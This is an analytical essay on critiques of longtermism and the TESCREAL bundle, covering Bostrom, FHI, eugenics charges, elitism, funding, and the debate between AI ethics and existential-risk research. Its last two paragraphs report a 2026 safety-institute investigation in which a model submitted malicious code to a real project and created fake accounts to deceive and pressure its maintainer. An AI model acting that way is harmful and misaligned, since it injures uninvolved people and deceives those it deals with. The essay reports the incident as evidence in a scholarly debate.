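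Torres found the email in 2022 and describes what followed in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig. Torres asked Sandberg whether the email was genuine. Sandberg apparently alerted Bostrom, who published it himself in January 2023 with an apology. Bostrom repudiated the email, said it did not represent his views then or now, and called his use of the slur repulsive. He also said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, though he favoured some uses of genetic screening by parents having IVF. He wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his area of expertise, and that he would leave that debate to others.

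That last answer drew the most serious criticism. Bostrom had disowned the email without saying that its claim about race was false, and Torres found it hard to avoid concluding that he still believed it. Torres also objected that the apology looked like public relations, because it opened with Bostrom's fear that someone would use old messages in "smear campaigns". Sandberg defended Bostrom on Twitter, saying that the email did not match the man he had known for 25 years and that it had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". Someone who had been a student in Britain in the mid-1990s replied that it was just as offensive then.

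The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned Bostrom's words, and Oxford opened an investigation. According to Bostrom's website, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. This is some evidence against Torres's guess about Bostrom's private beliefs. It doesn't settle the factual question that the apology left open, because a person can be sincerely sorry without answering it.

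Bostrom's email is relevant to whether readers can trust his judgement. His field relies heavily on personal judgement about which human traits are worth improving, and readers may reasonably want to know how he makes those judgements. Even on the worst reading, the email is not evidence about the chance of extinction or the value of future lives.

### Intelligence in the published work

Torres argues that the email fits a pattern in what Bostrom and Sandberg published later. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children until the species became "less brainy but more fertile". Torres suspects a racial implication, because white people then tended to have lower fertility than other groups.

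The passage looks worse in Torres's quotation than in the paper, where Bostrom lists the danger but largely dismisses it. He immediately adds that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, and that natural human evolution is probably too slow to matter before other developments make the issue moot. He also mentions that parents may soon be able to choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, which is the kind of second-wave thinking that Gebru and Torres describe.

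Other examples are harder to dismiss. Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the claim about IQ and fertility in a later book chapter, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of white and nonwhite Americans. In a chapter with the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu, Sandberg linked IQ to poverty, crime and welfare, using data from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that many critics regard as scientific racism. In 2014 Bostrom co-wrote a paper estimating that ten rounds of embryo selection might raise IQ by up to 130 points.

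In these examples Bostrom and Sandberg, like the old eugenicists, treat intelligence as measurable, partly inherited and well worth increasing. But someone can hold all three beliefs without ranking races, and citing a book's figures on poverty doesn't commit a writer to its views on race. Relying on such sources without discussing what is wrong with them does show poor judgement.

Gebru and Torres claim more broadly that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community. Torres supports this with a catalogue of the worst examples, which extends well beyond FHI to bloggers, podcasters and a 1997 web page by Extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Torres concedes that not every longtermist or effective altruist holds such views, but says that influential members express or at least tolerate them. Such a catalogue can show that prejudice exists in a movement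 and reaches its prominent members, but not how common the prejudice is or whether it is more common there than among other academics and programmers.

### Saving lives in rich countries

A passage in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis suggests that longtermist reasoning might favour rich people even without prejudice. Beckstead, who later worked at FHI, observed that rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving a life there might do more for future generations. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important than saving one in a poor country.

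Torres wrote in 2021 that such lines could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy. Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, calls this a particularly egregious case of selective quotation because the charge rests on three sentences from a 198-page thesis. She explains that Beckstead was comparing the side effects of saving different people and considered their lives equally valuable in themselves. She adds that other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. Beckstead acted accordingly while writing the thesis. On about $20,000 a year, he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty, and he founded the first American group of Giving What We Can.

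This clears Beckstead of valuing rich people more for their own sake. It doesn't fully answer the worry about the argument, because for strong longtermists a person's usefulness to posterity could easily outweigh everyone's equal worth. The lower cost of saving lives in poor countries is only a partial answer. If a charity can save a life there for a hundredth of the price, poor countries come first unless saving someone in a rich country does more than a hundred times as much for the far future, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that ratio.

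Beckstead does not mention race in his argument. But because wealth and race are correlated across the world, a policy based on it would tend to favour white people, even if nobody intended it to. "White supremacy" is a poor description of his reasoning, but a critic could fairly object to the likely result of applying it.

### Common premises or a common creed

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes the most careful case against treating the seven movements as one. Brennan is a rationalist, and the essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of effective altruism. Neither Brennan nor the publisher is neutral, but readers can judge the argument without having to trust either of them.

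Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label can help outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. But Brennan says both assume that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would make little sense to a medieval peasant until someone explained liberal democracy. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for a creed that everyone in it accepts, when an effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

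By 2026 Brennan thought the two men had even less in common. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes Brennan as saying Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people in AI safety expect it to kill everyone or make them immortal. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay, which said the two share the premise that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan also conceded rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen partly because "we have very similar views in a lot of ways".

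Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh went further in a 2023 essay, calling the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory. They argued that it lumps together incompatible philosophies and ignores each one's progressive wing. Both were still contesting the acronym in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* Hughes also has a stake, since he runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom.

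Gebru and Torres rely on published writings, open memberships and public donations, and they accept that people can work on AGI without subscribing to these ideologies, so "conspiracy theory" seems the wrong name for their argument. The objection that the ideologies are incompatible with one another is stronger. Extropians wanted free markets to steer the future, while Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, wants democratic governments to do much of the steering.

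Torres answers that these are family disputes, which "can be vicious" even though the two sides agree on almost everything else. In Torres's view, people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up both want humanity's descendants to colonise space, and they differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone and when society will be ready for it. Torres also counts effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid and unregulated AI development, as part of the bundle, though it has no letter in the acronym.

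The reply makes the label less useful. If the label covers both people who want a worldwide halt to AI development and people who want no rules at all, it cannot predict what someone wants a government to do about AI. At best it predicts which distant future they hope for, and it does that poorly for effective altruists who mainly want to buy malaria nets.

Torres's description of that future is largely accurate, at least for Bostrom. Torres says that even the best outcome of the AGI race would see our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Brennan objects when Torres calls transhumanists such as Yudkowsky pro-extinction, and describes Yudkowsky as "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Brennan allows that Torres may think a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality would not be Brennan, but complains of Torres's "vitriol and condescension".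 The disagreement is partly about what counts as survival. Since Bostrom counts re-engineered descendants as part of humanity, a future without any biological humans need not be an existential catastrophe in his sense. People who reject that definition have a substantial objection to FHI's central concept, and the objection doesn't depend on the eugenics charge.

Torres also calls the bundle a secular religion, with immortality, a last judgement and a heaven in outer space. The comparison has spread well beyond the academic left. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), written for a conservative Catholic magazine, treats the bundle as an imitation of Catholicism. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. A resemblance to religion may explain why some people find these ideas attractive,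 but forecasts about AI should still be judged on evidence about AI.

### What drives the race to build AGI

Gebru and Torres's claim about AGI is causal, and there is some good evidence of influence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. FHI also played a part. Early in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company" because many of its founders and early backers had ties to effective altruism. In a forthcoming entry in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*, Torres links the TESCREAL bundle to all the leading AI companies.

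Influencing AI development is not the same as driving it, though. Yudkowsky inspired people to build the technology he now wants to ban, which suggests that they took up his subject more readily than his conclusions. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service in May 2026 that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. One of these strands predates the Extropians by three decades. When John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, they already hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Gebru says that eugenic undertones go back to McCarthy's generation too, but if so, the goal can be explained without the seven later movements.

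Lazar also blamed the lack of serious intellectual engagement with TESCREAL on Gebru and Torres's habit of attacking critics on social media. Torres replied that the concept is still fairly new, that more people are using it, and that whether something is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Neither this reply nor the paper's evidence addresses the missing history, because reading texts and tracing money can show who influenced whom but not what would have happened without that influence. Finding that out would require comparing companies with and without these ties, and working out how much of the race comes from profit, prestige or rivalry between states.

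Gebru and Torres's engineering argument does not depend on their history being right. A company that sells a system for every purpose cannot test it for every purpose, whatever its founders believe about colonizing space. Evaluators can test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, without listing all possible uses, but a system that passes those tests may still have dangers they did not look for.

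## Whose values and whose risks: elitism, money and present harms from AI

### A minority's idea of a good future

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) makes a case against FHI's approach that does not depend on any link between transhumanism and eugenics. Cremer worked at FHI at the time, and Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both want scholars to study human extinction, but they object that the field's founders built their own idea of a good future into its basic terms.

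They call this way of thinking the "techno-utopian approach" and say it rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They mean it as an ideal type, so a writer can use parts of it without accepting the whole. They think the best-known books on existential risk, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*, draw heavily on it.

Bostrom's definition requires technological maturity, so it groups a nuclear war that soon kills everyone with a billion years in which people live sustainably and fairly but invent little. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would regard the two as morally equivalent.

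Bostrom's own figures weaken a reply he could make, that outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. In his 2013 paper, a billion years on Earth would allow 10¹⁶ lives, while a future of mostly emulated minds could hold 10⁵². By this measure, the fair but stagnant future achieves only one part in 10³⁶ of what was possible, so extinction is barely worse.

Ord defines existential risk more neutrally, as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and leaves the question of what that potential is to his "long reflection". He wants humanity to reach safety first and reflect afterwards, but Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody can list the threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. They grant that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, but Ord also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, and that is more debatable.

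Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to show that these values are unusual. In one, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs. In the other, from 2007, 90 per cent of 760 respondents from the World Transhumanist Association were male. Neither is good evidence about the public. Philosophers don't agree on a moral theory, as Cremer and Kemp say themselves, so any theory the field adopted would be a minority view among them. The second survey covers only people from one association, so it doesn't show how many others would accept its ideas. Still, a worldview that combines three premises can't be more common than the rarest of them, and Cremer and Kemp are probably right that few people hold all three.

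Cremer and Kemp take their definition of an elite from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who describes a group that holds decision-making powers and that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. Existential risk researchers are unlikely to be a random sample of the population, as is true of most academic fields, but they fit the definition less well on decision-making powers because FHI's staff did not make policy. Cremer and Kemp answer that such researchers influence people who do. As prime minister, Boris Johnson referred to Ord, and a London think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government. This influence falls short of decision-making power, but it makes the values behind the advice a public matter. When they republished the paper as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) went further, writing that the approach suits "the interests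 of elites who are also contributing to existential risk".

### What fear of extinction could justify

Cremer and Kemp also worry that governments could use a threat to the whole species to justify far greater powers than they have claimed in past emergencies. Leaders often respond to a threat by giving themselves emergency powers and then keep them, a habit the two call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly supported American surveillance two decades later. The threat of nuclear war left the president alone able to order a nuclear attack.

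Cremer and Kemp's main example from FHI is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom imagines a "black ball", an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and writes that dealing with one would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Everyone might wear a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Some effective altruists thought Cremer and Kemp had read the paper uncharitably, since Bostrom was describing what would follow if such a technology existed. But he published the argument in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and presented it in a TED talk. Conditional advice can also do harm if a government decides for itself that the condition holds.

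Bostrom's definition makes this problem worse. If giving up technological progress is an existential catastrophe, mass surveillance can seem preferable. People who don't think humanity must reach technological maturity can consider banning a dangerous invention instead. Cremer and Kemp point out that a 1976 convention seems to have curbed research on weather modification as a weapon, after the United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. They also noticed that existential risk researchers were often willing to stop dangerous work in biology but rarely proposed the same for AI. That has changed since 2021, most obviously with Yudkowsky's campaign to halt AI development.

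### Who should decide

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the science of catastrophe from the ethics of which futures are worth having. They would borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, which examine how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as the hazard itself. On this approach, researchers should ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, and by what routes, rather than whether it could kill everyone on its own.

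They would also recruit people with a wider range of beliefs and put the field's policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies. They expect ordinary citizens to be more cautious than experts and to refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for slightly better odds of an intergalactic future.

The history they cite gives reason to doubt that democracy is a dependable safeguard, since an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act. An assembly that spends weeks hearing evidence might resist panic better than a frightened legislature, but it would still leave out everyone not yet born. One effective altruist replied that ignoring future generations is undemocratic too. That is a fair point, but somebody would have to speak for those generations, which would reopen the dispute over who gets to choose.

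Another reply was that the field's unusual values make little practical difference. One commenter imagined someone who has no interest in transhumanism, wants eight billion ordinary people to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and cares about future generations only 1 per cent as much as about the present one. The commenter thought this person would mostly make the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

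The arithmetic partly supports this. If each life lasts a century, eight trillion people would live during that time. Weighted at 1 per cent, they count for as much as 80 billion people today, ten times the present population, which is a strong reason to prevent a deadly pandemic. But that is far too few for Bostrom's smallest cut in risk, one part in 10²⁰, to be worth more than a billion lives. This person would also be content with a future at today's level of technology, and so would have no reason to take risks to advance it. People with the two worldviews would agree about pandemics but could disagree sharply about whether to build advanced AI.

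A third reply is that people with different moral views care about different things, so perhaps each group should have extra influence over the subject it cares about most. Longtermists would then be over-represented in one small field and nearly absent from many others. This works while the field is only doing research, but everyone has a stake once it recommends something like worldwide surveillance. The commenter who made the argument mostly accepted this but trusted ordinary politics to bring in other interests before any such policy became law.

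### What people say when asked about extinction

Cremer and Kemp had little evidence about what the public wants from the far future. They cite a 2019 study in which Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a version of Parfit's comparison to people in Britain and the United States. Most respondents wanted to prevent extinction but did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. More respondents thought extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about long-term consequences, or told them that the future would otherwise be extremely good. Cremer and Kemp also cite a survey by Caviola and colleagues, which found that support for adding future people depends on context.

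So most people do not start out with Bostrom's view, but many move towards it when they accept his picture of the future. Defenders could credit the prompts with making people think harder, while critics could object that the prompts supplied the assumption in dispute.

More recently, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Their aim is to find effective messages, not to learn what people value. Someone may ignore a warning of extinction because it is unpleasant to think about, and still consider extinction the worst possible outcome.

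### Who paid for the research

FHI received $1.5 million from Elon Musk through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. By December 2021 it had also received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation set up by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Torres cited Musk's gift as evidence of longtermism's extraordinary success. The FHI employee who answered the *Aeon* essay said the sum was modest by Musk's standards, and even by those of research funding in general.

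That answers the claim about worldwide influence well, but the charge of dependence less well, because money that is trivial to a billionaire can keep a philosophy institute running, and Open Philanthropy gave over nine times as much. Cremer and Kemp add that wealthy donors often advise the institutes they fund. This shows that donors have an opportunity to influence these institutes, but Cremer and Kemp do not identify any conclusion that a donor changed.

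The philosopher Alice Crary sees a deeper problem than donors' influence on researchers. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argues that rich people support longtermism because it does not challenge the sources of their wealth. Longtermists try to add up well-being impartially, wherever and whenever it occurs. Crary thinks nobody can recognise structural injustice this way, because that requires knowing how particular institutions came to harm particular people. In her view, longtermists therefore see only what can be done within the existing economy. On climate change, for instance, she finds that Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements, but no deeper social change. She thinks this allows billionaires to see themselves as saviours of the world instead of beneficiaries of what is wrong with it.

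MacAskill writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary quotes the remark and dismisses it as empty rhetoric, since MacAskill's practical advice is to donate to effective nonprofits. Her complaint about his priorities is reasonable, but the remark counts against her stronger claim that longtermists can't think beyond the present system. Her objection to foundations that shape public life without answering to voters applies to much more than longtermism. The Ford Foundation, for example, has funded some of the AI ethics research discussed below.

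Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, extends the argument to technology companies. If artificial general intelligence would bring about a vast and happy future, building it looks like philanthropy, and the damage done along the way looks small. This fits Musk, who has said of his businesses that "they are philanthropy". The argument fits less well with Yudkowsky, who is close to longtermism but demands that governments halt AI research and bomb rogue data centres, a position very inconvenient for AI companies. Crary mentions his demand as the extreme case.

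### Extinction and the harms already here

Many researchers in AI ethics, who study the harm that AI systems do to people now, think talk of extinction makes their work harder. In 2022 Gebru published "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" in *Wired*. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype" in *Scientific American*. The harms that concern them and their colleagues include discrimination, the exploitation of workers who prepare training data, and the growing power of a few companies. One deployed health algorithm, for example, referred too few Black patients for care.

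The objection is partly about scarce attention and partly about who benefits. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, report that Gebru told a conference in June 2023 that warnings of extinction were a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. As they set out the argument, talk of extinction attracts investment, gives executives a leading role in policy, and turns companies and legislators towards future systems, all of which draws effort away from present harms.

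Swoboda and colleagues find the causal links unproven. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have signed warnings about extinction, and so have many academics with nothing to sell. (One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.)

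Policy and funding offer mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects linked to existential risk, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Gebru's institute received a new $1.1 million grant from the Ford Foundation in August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction were widely reported. None of this shows what ethics researchers would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

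In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) looked for the shift in research itself, using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers, while ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field's idea of "humanity" leaves out the people AI already harms.

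The missing subjects are a real gap, though their definitions placed most work on social bias under ethics from the start. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year, even if their share at the mainstream conferences had slipped to 4.2 per cent by 2025. Little of the safety research was about extinction. Only 28 of the safety papers were about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and most of the rest were about understanding, attacking or training current models.

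### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on 10,800 people in three online experiments. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated AI's risks. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

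| Experiment (2024) | Participants | AI can cause them (1–5) | They are likely (1–10) | They would matter (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May | 3,000, half US and half UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

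*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from Hoes and Gilardi's study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the result leaves open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention, which is where Gebru and Bender's objection is strongest.

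AI safety and AI ethics researchers largely work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Their method exaggerates the division, since 51 per cent of researchers with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whom. Separate communities may compete for money or grow side by side, so the gap is not itself evidence of distraction.

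Some of the concerns also overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the AI risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8 per cent, and the centralisation of power second, at 23.5 per cent. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, suggest that much of the remaining disagreement depends on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Money spent on that risk is wasted if the chance is negligible, but neglecting the risk would be reckless if the chance is substantial.

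The evidence on that point has changed since Gebru and Bender wrote. In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea of AI getting out of control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an investigation of one of its own tests, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often.

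One attack on a software project is far less serious than human extinction, and the claim that AI could cause extinction still depends on argument. But critics can no longer dismiss misaligned behaviour as a thought experiment. Crary doubts that language models will become agents, meaning beings that can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. A model can evidently do damage whether or not it is an agent in this sense. The AI system also tried to deceive the project's maintainer, a living person, so the incident is as relevant to the study of present harms as to the study of future ones.
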